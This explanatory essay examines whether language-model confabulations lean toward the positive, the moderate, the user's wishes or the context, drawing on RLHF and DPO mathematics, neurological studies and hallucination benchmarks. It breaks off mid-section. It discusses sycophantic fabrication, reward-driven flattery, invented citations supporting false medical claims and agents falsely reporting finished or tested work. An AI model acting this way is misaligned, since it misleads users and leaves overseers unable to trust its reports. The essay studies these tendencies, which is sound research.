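# Whether AI Confabulations Lean Toward the Agreeable and the Sanitized

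## What confabulation is and what a directional bias in it would look like

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting what should come next. Some of what they produce is false, but it reads as smoothly as what is true. These false statements are usually called hallucinations, though many researchers prefer confabulation, a term from neurology for when patients sincerely recount things that never happened. Most research on the problem measures how often it occurs. Less research examines whether the false statements depart from the truth at random or tend to be nicer, milder or more welcome than the truth.

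Suppose a manager asks a model to summarize a scanned four-page staff review. The review is harsh, with missed deadlines and a formal warning on page one and advice against promotion on page four. Pages two and three scanned badly, so the model receives almost no text from them. A careful summary would mention the gap, but the model's summary reports the missed deadlines and adds that the employee works well with colleagues and has made steady progress. Nothing on the readable pages supports those additions.

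One such summary is just a mistake. But if the model fills gaps with mild praise nine times in ten, a company that reads a thousand of its summaries will form a better opinion of its staff than the reviewers had. These errors have a directional bias, which means they tend to lean in the same direction and so don't cancel out when averaged.

### Which errors count as confabulation

In the broad sense, a confabulation is a false or unsupported statement that a model produces fluently as if it were true. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the word about as broadly in its 2024 guidance on generative AI, both for "confidently stated but erroneous or false content" and for output that departs from the material in the prompt or contradicts an earlier part of the same text.

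Whether a claim is unsupported matters as much as whether it is false. If the employee does get on well with colleagues, the summary is right only by luck. The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti makes the same point about people in *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), where she prefers to define confabulation by its lack of grounding because someone with no access to the evidence can still give a true answer by accident. She also requires that the person sincerely believe the story, a condition that the definition for models leaves out. In that definition, "as if it were true" describes only how the text reads.

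In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) define confabulations much more narrowly, as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts off the model's sampling of words. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model given identical instructions sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. The definition excludes cases in which a model is consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, or fails systematically at reasoning. The paper's detection method is to ask the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning, and the paper states that this does not help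 when outputs are systematically bad.

This definition largely excludes directional error. A model that inserts the same compliment on every run is wrong, but not arbitrarily, so it does not confabulate in this sense. However, errors can be arbitrary in their details and still lean in a consistent direction. Ten runs on the staff review might produce ten different compliments, about punctuality in one and teamwork in another. A test that looks only for disagreement between runs would detect the variation but not the bias toward praise.

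Other researchers have defined the word the opposite way. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), a confabulation is an error that persists across seeds and sampling settings, typically because the training data lacked the information. Farquhar and colleagues exclude roughly this kind of error. Their definition is still in use. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, also from 2026, describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated attempts. Two papers on "confabulation" from the same year can therefore be counting almost entirely different errors. The question of direction requires the broad sense, because either narrow one settles part of the answer in advance.

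An output is faithful if it reports what its source says, whether or not the source is right. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark for detecting scientific confabulations, also distinguishes faithfulness from truth. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) sorts hallucinations into those that conflict with world knowledge and those that conflict with the input. If the reviewer wrongly accused the employee of missing deadlines, a faithful summary repeats the accusation. A summary that left it out would be kinder and closer to the facts, but it would be unfaithful.

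### Inventing, leaving out and rewording

The praise for teamwork is invented, but the summary could have been milder than the review without inventing anything. It could have left out the formal warning, or kept every point but softened "repeatedly missed deadlines" to "has room to grow in time management".

Strictly speaking, only the invention is a confabulation. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* (Bernecker, 2017) draws a similar distinction for human memory. It divides memory errors into omissions, which are failures to remember, and commissions, which are false memories, and counts confabulation among the commissions. Rewording doesn't fit neatly into either category, and there is no exact point at which a softened claim becomes an unsupported one. "Room to grow" is a fair if gentle description of someone who was late twice, but it is close to false for someone on a formal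 warning.

The distinction matters because the three require different evidence. Every summary leaves things out, so omission shows a lean only if harsh material is dropped at a higher rate than the rest. A reader can identify an invention without comparing rates, by finding a sentence in the summary that has no basis in the source. However, the usual way to measure a change of tone is to score the whole source and the whole summary and calculate the difference. If the score rises from −3 to −1, any of the three could be responsible, alone or in combination. Most studies of language models score whole texts like this, so a finding that summaries are more positive than their sources doesn't by itself show a bias in what models make up.

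### Four directions an error can take

"Milder" is also too vague, because it could refer to any of four biases. An error can lean positive, making things sound better than they are. It can lean moderate, toward the middle of the scale, so that terrible becomes poor and superb becomes good. It can avoid conflict, leaving out or softening disputes and blame whatever the general tone. Or it can lean toward what the user would like to hear, which is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy.

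For an ordinary request about a harsh review, the four are hard to tell apart. Invented praise is positive, pulls a very negative document toward the middle, avoids a quarrel, and is something most people would be happy enough to read. "Sanitized" is a reasonable name for much of this. A sanitized text is milder than the truth because it leaves out or softens something harsh, blameworthy or contested.

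The agreeable answer changes if the manager instead writes that the employee has been a nightmare and that the summary is for a dismissal hearing. A model with a positive lean would still fill the unreadable pages with praise. One with a moderate lean would describe middling performance, and one that avoids conflict might report that the employee and a colleague talked over a disagreement and settled it. An agreeable model would invent a new complaint, because this manager wants a negative summary. A model that always told people what they wanted to hear would therefore look consistently positive only while its users were hoping for good news.

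A glowing review with two unreadable pages distinguishes a positive lean from a moderate one. When asked about the whole review, a model that leans positive will fill the gap with more praise, while one that leans moderate will add a reservation or two.

### Signed error

To measure a directional bias, researchers need a signed error. For example, they can score valence, meaning how positive or negative a text or statement is, on a scale from −5 to +5. The signed error is the valence of the output minus the valence of the source (or of the truth, where it is known). If a review scores −3 and its summary scores −1, the error is +2.

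Suppose one model summarizes four reviews with errors of +2, −2, +1 and −1, which average zero. A second model makes errors of +2, +1, +1 and 0, which average +1. Most accuracy scores ignore the sign and would rank the second model higher, because its errors have an average size of 1, against 1.5 for the first. Squaring the errors, which is also common, gives the same ranking, with averages of 1.5 and 2.5. But the second model is worse for anyone who reads many summaries. If the same pattern holds over a hundred reviews with independent errors, the first model's average error will typically be within about 0.16 of zero. The second model's will be near +1, and more reviews will tend to bring it closer to +1.

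However, the plain average can miss a systematic bias. If a model halves the valence of everything it summarizes, reviews at −4, +4, −2 and +2 produce summaries at −2, +2, −1 and +1. The errors are +2, −2, +1 and −1, the same numbers as in the earlier example of harmless scatter. They still average to zero, but here each error depends on the valence of the source. Detecting a lean toward moderation therefore means testing for that dependence, with favourable sources as well as harsh ones. With harsh sources alone, moderation and positivity give the same result. Detecting an agreeable lean requires comparing summaries of the same source written for people who want opposite things. Conflict avoidance may not show up on a valence scale at all, since a cheerful account of a dispute can score the same as a cheerful account that leaves the dispute out.

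### How developers train a language model

Much of the argument over direction turns on which stage of training could put one there.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers feed a network a huge amount of text and adjust it step by step to give a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that came next. NIST attributes confabulation to this design, because the output approximates the statistical distribution of the training data and a likely continuation can be false. If the middle of a staff review is missing, the likely continuation is whatever staff reviews tend to contain at that point.

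Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model further on examples, usually requests paired with replies that people or other models wrote. The model learns the form and tone of a helpful answer from these examples. If nearly all the replies are full answers and hardly any report that a page was illegible, the model also learns to favor full answers over such reports.

Preference training comes next. Raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict their choices. In the standard formula, the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the reward model's score and σ converts any number into a probability. An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred. The score does not measure truth separately. A rater who cannot see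 pages two and three cannot mark down the invented praise, and if the praise makes the answer more attractive, its score goes up.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train the language model to score highly with a reward model, while a KL penalty holds it near its starting point. Training maximizes the average of r − β × KL(π‖π₀), where r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and KL measures how much the two models' probabilities differ. A smaller β lets the model move further from π₀ to increase its reward, including reward that the raters never meant to give.

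Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but uses no separate reward model. For each pair of a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l, it minimizes −log σ(β[log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]). This makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, with the starting model π₀ as the baseline for both. Because the pairs reflect the raters' tastes, DPO still trains the model toward them.

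### The same question in neurology

Before language models existed, neurologists were already arguing about the direction of confabulation in their patients, most of whom have memory disorders after brain damage. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) describes a woman of 67 who told her doctor that her illness had begun with a sore throat, which kept her home from school until her mother called the doctor. Such cases are a precedent for asking about bias in models, but they aren't evidence about the answer, because a damaged brain and a trained network have different histories, and patients aren't trained with a reward model. The studies are still useful, partly because in some of them researchers rated the false statements separately, which they seldom do in research on models.

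The main evidence that confabulations lean toward the pleasant comes from Fotopoulou, Conway and colleagues (2008), in *Is the content of confabulation positive?*. They elicited false memories from ten confabulating patients, ten healthy people and four patients who had amnesia but did not confabulate, then had people who did not know the hypothesis rate the transcripts. The confabulating patients distorted their past in a significantly more pleasant and self-enhancing way than the controls did. Oddly, patients who were more depressed produced more positive confabulations.

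*Confabulation* (Fotopoulou, Conway and Solms, 2007) found that, in a recognition test, confabulating patients were more likely than other amnesic patients to take past events for current ones, especially pleasant events. The test measured which memories patients accepted, not what they made up. In *Self-serving confabulation in prose recall* (Fotopoulou, Conway and colleagues, 2008), patients retold short positive, negative and neutral stories, some learned as if about themselves and others about someone else. They distorted the stories favourably only when the stories were negative and about themselves, and this time the distortion had no significant correlation with mood. So the bias was toward a better picture of the speaker, which is narrower than a bias toward cheerfulness. The measure also did not separate invention from omission and rewording.

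Armin Schnider's group in Geneva doubts that a wish for pleasant memories explains the disorder. On their account, patients who act on their confabulations have lost a filter in the orbitofrontal cortex, behind the eyes, that sorts memories relevant to the present from those that are not. Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016), in *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, tested whether pleasant material affects that filter. They showed 19 healthy people a run of neutral and positive pictures, then repeated the pictures in a new order. In each run, they asked which pictures had already appeared in that run. The second run requires the filter because every picture is already familiar. The electrical signature of filtering was equally strong for both kinds of picture. The experiment included no patients and no confabulations to rate, so the result bears on why the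 filter fails but is very weak evidence about which way the content leans. Liverani and colleagues also say that motives might still shape what a patient confabulates.

In their clinical observations, patients of this type mostly act out routines, such as setting off for a business meeting, but some have repeatedly tried to arrange funerals for relatives who were alive. Dalla Barba and La Corte also note reports of "negative, dark content", though only in a single sentence and without a count. They found that most confabulations are habits and repeated events that the patient mistakes for one particular occasion. If that is right, confabulations lean toward what is usual for the patient, and they would look pleasant in someone whose usual life had been pleasant.

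A few dark cases cannot refute a claim about the average, but a group study can challenge it. In *Confabulations are emotionally charged, but not always for the best*, Bajo, Fleminger and Kopelman (2010) collected true and false memories from 24 patients, and two judges rated each memory as pleasant, neutral or unpleasant. Both pleasant and unpleasant ratings were more common among the false memories than the true ones. The tone of a patient's memories, true and false, tended to match the patient's mood, the opposite of the 2008 result. Because the true and false memories came from the same patients, a patient's generally positive or negative tone could not be mistaken for a bias in the false ones. Researchers studying models could make the same comparison in the staff review by rating the summary's supported and unsupported sentences separately.

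## Four views of which way fabricated content leans

Few studies rate a model's false statements separately from its true ones, so most beliefs about which way the false ones lean come from reasoning about how developers train and test models. Four positions are plausible. Fabrications may not lean in any direction. They may lean toward what pleases people, or toward the bland middle. Or they may follow the context, matching the tone of the question, whether admiring or hostile. Hardly anyone defends a position in exactly these words, and the best case for each draws on research into related problems, such as why models guess and why their prose sounds alike.

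### Fabrication has no direction

In the best-developed theory of why models make things up, whether an answer is pleasant makes no difference. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. The theory best fits errors like these, which are neither flattering nor unkind.

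The argument starts from a task that looks easier than writing, which is judging whether a text is valid. Divide all the plausible texts a model could produce into valid ones, V, and errors, E, and assume that the training data contain no errors. Then build a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are random errors. Any language model can sit this test without further training, because it already assigns every text a probability. Count a text as accepted if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as rejected otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any model,

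error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate on the test) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The proof considers two kinds of mistake the model can make on the test. The first is accepting an error. Each error makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model accepts it only if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so an accepted error is at least twice as common in the model's own writing. The second is rejecting a valid text, which happens when the model gives too little probability to something people really write. If the model is calibrated, the total probability it gives to all the texts it considers unlikely matches how often they occur. The valid ones can account for at most |V|/|E| of that total, so the rest must fall on errors.

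δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated in this sense. Pretraining keeps it small, because if a model gave the accepted texts too much or too little probability overall, scaling that probability up or down would improve its predictions. The ratio |V|/|E| is also small for a question like a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers and one right one, apart from "I don't know".

The test is hardest for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it can't infer a stranger's birthday from their name. For such facts, Kalai and colleagues tie the error rate to the share of training facts that appear exactly once. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays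 wrong. The full bound subtracts δ and some corrections, which come to about one percentage point for a billion training examples. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because these appear so often in the data. Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala had proved a simpler version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), without prompts or the option of saying "I don't know".

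Developers work hard to reduce errors after pretraining, but many survive, and Kalai and colleagues blame grading. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance, as it does on many multiple-choice exams. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave a little.

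Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this incentive on 4,326 factual questions and four models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They had each model answer twice and abstain if its two answers disagreed. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject this change. When the question stated the penalty for an error, the version that could abstain scored higher at every penalty they tried.

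In Kalai and colleagues' formal model of arbitrary facts, the right answer to each question is drawn uniformly at random from the possible answers, so the proof would still hold if every flattering answer were replaced with an insulting one. They don't claim that real errors have no direction. They list as a limitation that their framework doesn't distinguish errors of different sizes, and it doesn't distinguish errors by direction either. The no-direction view extends their theory by adding that if ignorance produces the errors and grading rewards any confident guess, there is no particular reason for the guesses to flatter anyone.

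That extra step is weaker than it looks because many gaps, unlike a missing birthday, have one answer that is more likely than the others. Suppose that 70 of 100 employees get on well with their colleagues, that the relevant page is missing from all 100 reviews, and that the model has only the 70% figure to go on. A calibrated model will write "gets on well" 70% of the time, whoever the employee is. It will write praise for about 21 of the 30 difficult employees and criticism for about 21 of the 70 easygoing ones, so its errors balance, but it is right only 58 times in 100. A model that always writes "gets on well" is right 70 times, so it scores higher when graded on accuracy, and all 30 of its errors are undeserved praise.

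This can happen even if nobody enjoys praise. Where bad news is the norm, as in accident reports, the same grading would favour undeserved blame. So a theory that doesn't distinguish good news from bad can still predict a bias towards one or the other, depending on which is common in the genre. Researchers who tested only the 30 difficult employees could be misled, because they would find only undeserved praise, even from the calibrated model. Praise is the only mistake it can make about those employees.

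In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) ran 14 models on 10,923 prompts, broke about 150,000 answers into individual claims and used automatic checks to find the false ones. They then searched large training corpora to see where some of the false claims came from. They distinguished errors made even though the right fact is in the data (Type A), errors that repeat something false in the data or take something from it out of context (Type B), and errors made when the data contains neither the right fact nor the false one (Type C).

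How the errors related to the training data varied by subject. When models wrote code that called on nonexistent software packages, the data contained from 38% to 72% of the package names, depending on the model. Some were names programmers had given to private files, and others were outdated. When models named the wrong college for a US senator, the right college was usually in the data. When they described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names seldom appeared in the same document, so the data gave the story little support.

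The senators don't fit a theory that attributes errors only to facts too rare to learn. Kalai and colleagues allow for such cases by adding that a model may be a poor fit even for facts it has seen many times, and they give book and article references as an example. The source of an error also matters for its direction, because errors copied from the data can inherit the data's lean, while errors with no basis in the data leave more room for the model's own tendencies.

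Ravichander and colleagues also examined 100 unsupported statements from news summaries by the better models. In 83 of them, the model had misread or scrambled something in the article, and the other 17 introduced a fact from outside it. If that holds for staff reviews, a summary is more likely to attach the formal warning to the wrong person than to invent one. They examined individual false statements, which is the right unit, but sorted them by origin and not by tone. The models were also no newer than GPT-4 and Llama 3, and for most of them the researchers had to search public corpora in place of the real training data.

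### Fabrication leans toward what pleases

People like good news, and preference training teaches models what people like. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a legal analysis of how regulators treat hallucination, repeats the charge that RLHF has produced a people-pleaser that "earnestly fabricates answers to preserve our feelings". It calls this sycophancy hallucination. One form in its taxonomy is flattery bias, where a model describes someone as favourably as possible to stay in favour or avoid conflict. The taxonomy does not measure how common the problem is.

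The mathematics of RLHF makes a better case. If training reaches the exact maximum of its objective, the average of r − β × KL(π‖π₀), the result is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β),

where x is the prompt, y is an answer and ∝ means "proportional to". To see why, write the KL term as the average of log(π/π₀). The whole objective then equals −β times the average of log(π / (π₀ · exp(r/β))). Apart from a constant, that is −β times the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. So training multiplies the original probability of every answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. DPO aims at the same optimum by another route.

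Now compare a pleasant answer with an unpleasant one. The rescaling affects both equally, so it drops out, and what remains is

new odds = old odds × exp(Δr/β),

where Δr is the amount by which the reward for the pleasant answer exceeds the reward for the unpleasant one. Say that Δr/β is 1.5. The factor is then about 4.5.

Suppose page two of the staff review is readable and contains the statement that the employee quarrels with everyone. The starting model assigns a probability of only 1% to the pleasant falsehood that the employee gets on well with colleagues, which is odds of 1 to 99. Training multiplies the odds by 4.5, so the probability rises to about 4%. If the page is blank, the model has no evidence either way and might start at 50%. Even odds become 4.5 to 1, and the probability rises to about 82%. The same preference for good news therefore adds 3 percentage points when the page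 is readable and 32 when it is blank. With β half as large, the factor would be about 20, and the two probabilities would rise to 17% and 95%.

The most distinctive prediction of the pleasing view is that the lean should be largest where a model has the least knowledge, which is also where fabrication is most likely. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove a general form of this result for any attribute that an answer either has or lacks. If answers with the attribute start at probability p, the change is proportional to p(1 − p) times the gap in average exp(r/β) between answers with and without it. The value of p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the amplification nearly disappears when the model is already confident.

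Strictly, p(1 − p) measures how much a model's answers vary, not how little information it has. If a model has no information about an employee but always gives the same answer, training has little variation to act on. A small change can also matter if it happens often enough. An increase from 1% to 4% quadruples the pleasant falsehoods in cases where the model had the correct information, and people ask far more questions of that kind than questions the model has no information to answer.

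The derivation assumes that the reward does not penalize the falsehood enough to cancel the bonus for pleasantness. Suppose Δr/β is the bonus minus the penalty. A bonus of 2.5 and a penalty of 1 give the 1.5 in the example. With the same bonus and a penalty of 4, Δr/β is −1.5, and training pushes the pleasant falsehood down from 50% to about 18%. But the penalty depends on someone noticing the error, and a rater looking at the same blank pages can't. The penalty may therefore be weakest where the model's answers can shift the most.

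Reward models do often penalize falsehoods. Shapira and colleagues found that public reward models favoured agreement with a user's mistake on roughly 30–40% of the prompts tested, and scored the correction higher on the majority. Those prompts were mostly factual questions, which a reward model might well be able to score correctly. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) links biases in preference models to artifacts in the training data, so a bias need not come from raters' considered judgment.

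The choice between two answers also leaves out a third, saying that the page is blank. If raters reward that honest answer well enough, training could make invented praise and invented blame both rare. The relative odds of praise and blame would still shift by the same factor, so the remaining fabrications would lean as far as they would without the third answer.

Some indirect evidence comes from arbitrary choices, where no answer is correct. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) measured how far models' picks in such choices departed from chance. When one option was framed positively and the other mentioned a "10% failure rate", every model except Qwen-3.6 in English overwhelmingly chose the positive one. Most models also had strong preferences on other emotion-laden choices, but those preferences did not consistently lean the same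 way. Because the models were picking from a list, the results are evidence of a preference for positive wording more than of a tendency to invent good news.

### Fabrication leans toward the middle

According to the pleasing view, raters are drawn to praise. A rival account is that they are drawn to the familiar, so training removes anything unusual from what models write, including extravagant praise as well as harsh criticism.

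This account has a mechanism in the same equation. Zhang and colleagues, whose work *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) discusses, gave the name typicality bias to raters' preference for familiar text and identified it as a root cause of the loss of variety after preference training. Suppose the reward contains a bonus for familiarity equal to α · log π₀(y|x), so that an answer scores higher the more probable it already was. Substituting that into the optimum gives

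π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp(other rewards/β).

An exponent above 1 shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones. For example, a model with no information about an employee's rating on a five-point scale from terrible to superb might start with probabilities of 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10%. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and the probabilities become about 4%, 15%, 62%, 15% and 4%. Both extremes lose more than half their probability, even though no one preferred praise or blame.

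The typical answer can also be favourable, though. Managers tend to write kindly, so the starting probabilities for staff reviews might be more like 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 25%, from worst to best. Squaring those leaves less than 5% for the two unfavourable ratings together and 58% for "good". The average rating rises from 0.7 to almost 1.0 on a scale from −2 to +2, although the share of "superb" falls slightly. Where mild praise is standard, a preference for typical answers looks much like a preference for pleasant ones. Telling them apart requires a genre whose usual tone is neutral or harsh.

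Another argument for the middle does not depend on familiarity. Binary grading favours the single most probable answer, but people judge many errors by how far off they are. Suppose an employee is equally likely to deserve a rating of −4 or +4, and a rater penalises each guess by the square of its error. A guess of +4 is exactly right half the time and off by 8 the other half, so its average penalty is 32. A guess of 0 is always off by 4, so its average penalty is only 16. Writing "Performance was mixed" would therefore be the safest choice, even though that description is certainly wrong.

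Several findings fit this view. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* cites work by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and DPO reduced it. On between 40% and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all the answers a model gave to the same question after alignment had the same meaning. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that aligned models write less varied text than their base models, both word by word and in overall structure. Invented names in AI fiction are a familiar example. Google's Gemma models often use "Elara", and other models often use "Elias".

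But a narrower range of answers is not necessarily more moderate. A model that gives the same answer every time may know the answer, or it may be repeating an extreme claim. The name "Elara", for example, is no more moderate than any other. The narrowing does show that a fabricated detail can be highly repeatable. The detection method of Farquhar and colleagues, which looks for disagreement between runs, would miss such a detail.

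Labelling tasks give more direct evidence about tone. In *MultiSoc-4D* (2026), ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok labelled Bengali social media posts from fixed lists of options. They marked 65% of the posts "Neutral" in sentiment, put about half in the category "Other", and found no hateful content in 95%. All four gave very similar distributions, and *MultiSoc-4D* describes this as ambiguous posts falling into conservative fallback classes. Some of that skew could be accurate, because a collection with little hate speech should get few hate labels. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, models that had to choose between "Yes", "No" and "Maybe" also tended to pick "Maybe".

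A model can choose "Neutral" from a list without inventing any content, but it can't fabricate a sentence that way. The middle view therefore depends on a further claim, that models fill gaps in prose as cautiously as they fill in forms. That is plausible for a staff review, where "meets expectations" is always available, but it is less clear what a cautious invention would be when a lawyer asks for a precedent and none exists.

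### Fabrication follows its context

The remaining view is that fabricated content has no fixed lean. A pretrained model produces likely continuations, so on this view the lean depends on the asker's premise or on the kind of writing the request suggests.

HALOGEN contains some of the clearest examples of models fabricating content to fit a question's false premise. Ravichander and colleagues asked models to describe "the famous meeting" between pairs of people who could not have met, such as Friedrich Nietzsche and James Watt. GPT-4 went along with almost none of these requests, but Mistral 7B described a meeting for 68% of the pairs and Alpaca 7B for 87%. The researchers also asked for scientific references supporting false claims, such as that chloroquine can cure coronavirus. GPT-4 responded to 48% of those requests, and on average about a third of the titles it supplied had no match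 in a scholarly index. An invented reference for a false medical claim gives the user what they asked for, but it isn't especially cheerful or moderate.

*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists this pattern as a cause of hallucination and notes that models may elaborate on false details in a prompt. It adds that some models have an "overly confirmatory tendency", which makes the elaboration more convincing.

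For most requests, following the prompt's premise also pleases the user, but the two tendencies have different origins. If premise-following comes from text prediction, a model should do it before any preference training. Preference training may then add to it, because the reward r(x,y) depends on the prompt as well as the answer. Shapira and colleagues describe a rater bias that depends on the prompt in this way. It favours answers that endorse whatever stance the user has signalled, so it can favour opposite claims in answers to users on opposite sides of the same issue. A model trained on such ratings would learn to agree with the user, and its answers could be kind or cruel depending on the user's stance.

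The other source of context is human writing in general, in which people report crimes and gossip about scandals. A model that has learned these habits should make up dark details when it writes in a dark genre. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) reports that transmission chains, in which each model passes on the text it received from the one before, have shown human-like biases toward threatening as well as positive information. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) also studies transmission between AI systems. Li and colleagues recall that ChatGPT told a Norwegian man who had asked about himself that he had murdered his children. This answer was far from pleasing, and nothing in the man's question, as they describe it, invited it.

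The murder story is a serious problem for any claim that fabrications are always agreeable, but one case can't settle which way they lean on average. The context view is hard to test because, after the fact, someone can attribute the story to the style of crime reporting, just as they could have attributed a glowing profile to the style of company websites. The view yields a testable prediction only if researchers choose the context in advance. For example, they could remove the same paragraph from an obituary and from an indictment and compare what a model puts in its place. The neurological parallel is Dalla Barba and La Corte's account of confabulations as misplaced habits.

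### Where the predictions differ

More than one of these views could be partly right. A base model might take the direction of its inventions from the context, and preference training might then shift all of them upward. The no-direction view can also serve as a baseline for the others, since they all have to explain why a model invents anything instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Researchers can still test the views against one another, because each leads to predictions that conflict with those of at least one other view.

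A model's reports on its own work are a good place to test these views, because the person asking usually hopes for success and often can't see what happened. An AI agent might spend an hour on a programming task and lose track of whether it ran the final tests. If fabrication has no direction, the agent should wrongly report failure about as often as success. If fabrication leans toward what pleases, the typical error should be false success, in which the agent claims to have done or checked something it did not. If it leans toward the middle, the agent should report "mostly complete, with some minor issues remaining", whether the program worked perfectly or not at all. And if it follows context, the wording of the request should matter, so that "confirm that the tests pass" and "list what you broke" lead to different fabrications about the same work.

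A false report of success would not by itself prove the pleasing view. If most programming tasks in the training data end well, a model that makes the most probable guess will also report success, even without preference training. Comparing models before and after preference training is meant to separate these explanations. In the table, the predictions for the no-direction view assume calibrated guesses, and those for the pleasing view assume that raters reward pleasant content whoever is asking. If raters reward agreement instead, the pleasing view makes the same prediction for hostile askers as the context view.

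| View | Sign of the drift | Before and after preference training | Friendly and hostile askers | Reports on the model's own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No direction | Zero on average | No lean at either stage | No difference | False failures about as common as false successes |
| Toward what pleases | Positive | Weak or absent before; clear after, and larger when β is small | Pleasant inventions for both | Mostly false success, above all where the model is unsure and raters could not check |
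| Toward the middle | Positive for harsh sources, negative for glowing ones | Some before; more after | Moderate inventions for both | Failures and full successes both become "mostly done" |
| With the context | Depends on the premise and the genre | Present before; training that rewards agreement adds to it | Praise for friendly askers, blame for hostile ones | Success if the request presumes success, faults if it presumes faults |

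## Do summaries drift toward the positive or toward the neutral?

Summaries are useful for detecting a lean because they can be compared with their sources. Cheerful sources are the best test of whether summaries drift toward the positive or toward the neutral, because either drift would make harsh sources milder. Almost every experiment scores whole texts, though, so a change in tone doesn't necessarily mean that a summary contains a false statement.

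### Five emotions and a hundred retellings

The most detailed evidence comes from *Lost Before Translation*, in which Bijean Ghafouri and Emilio Ferrara ran transmission chains with Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash. They gave the model a text and asked it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only that message and the same instruction. They ran 100 chains of 100 steps each for every starting text. At the end of each chain, one more copy passed the message on to a human reader.

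One study used five made-up social media posts in which the writer shared the same news of leaving a job after five years and moving to Seattle for a new one. Each post expressed a different emotion: disgust, anger, anxiety, hope or joy. A language model then rated the valence of each version from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), with 4 as neutral. Disgust and anxiety have two values at step 100 because the values differ between the paper's tables.

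| Emotion in the original post | Original | After 100 steps | After the step for a human reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 1.01 | 4.09 or 4.93 | 5.93 |
| Anger | 1.28 | 2.24 | 3.67 |
| Anxiety | 1.21 | 2.05 or 2.55 | 5.14 |
| Hope | 7.00 | 6.75 | 6.81 |
| Joy | 7.00 | 6.81 | 6.80 |

This looks like a positive lean. The limits of the scale don't explain it, because joy barely moved even though it had as much room to fall as disgust had to rise.

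The disgusted posts changed the most. After 100 steps, the rating model classed only 4% of them as disgust, with 61% as hope and 33% as anxiety. Gemini could have produced much of this shift by deleting the disgust, without adding optimism. The post announces a new job in a new city, which is ordinary news once the condemnation is removed. The rating model had to choose one of the five emotions, with no neutral option, and hope is probably the nearest fit. The lower of the two valence figures, 4.09, supports this reading because it is almost exactly neutral, though the higher figure supports it less.

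The angry posts are harder to explain by deletion. On a separate scale from 0 to 5, their hope score rose from 0.02 to 1.51, although 94% of them still read mainly as angry. The scores can't show whether Gemini added some encouragement or the news of the job simply sounded more hopeful with less anger around it.

The results of a companion study in the same paper point the other way. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote five more posts about a career change, this time varying the strength of emotion from a flat announcement to capital letters and crying. All five began on the positive side of the scale, with valence between 5.12 and 6.12, but after 100 steps they had drifted to between 3.01 and 4.91. Strong emotion also faded. The most intense post fell from 6.75 to 3.65 on a seven-point intensity scale, and the next most intense fell from 5.05 to 1.50, leaving it flatter than a post that had started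 out only mildly emotional.

### Where repeated rewriting ends up

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* has a simple way to put the two results on the same footing. Perez and colleagues fit a straight line to a property of the texts, such as valence, before and after a chain:

end = I + s × start.

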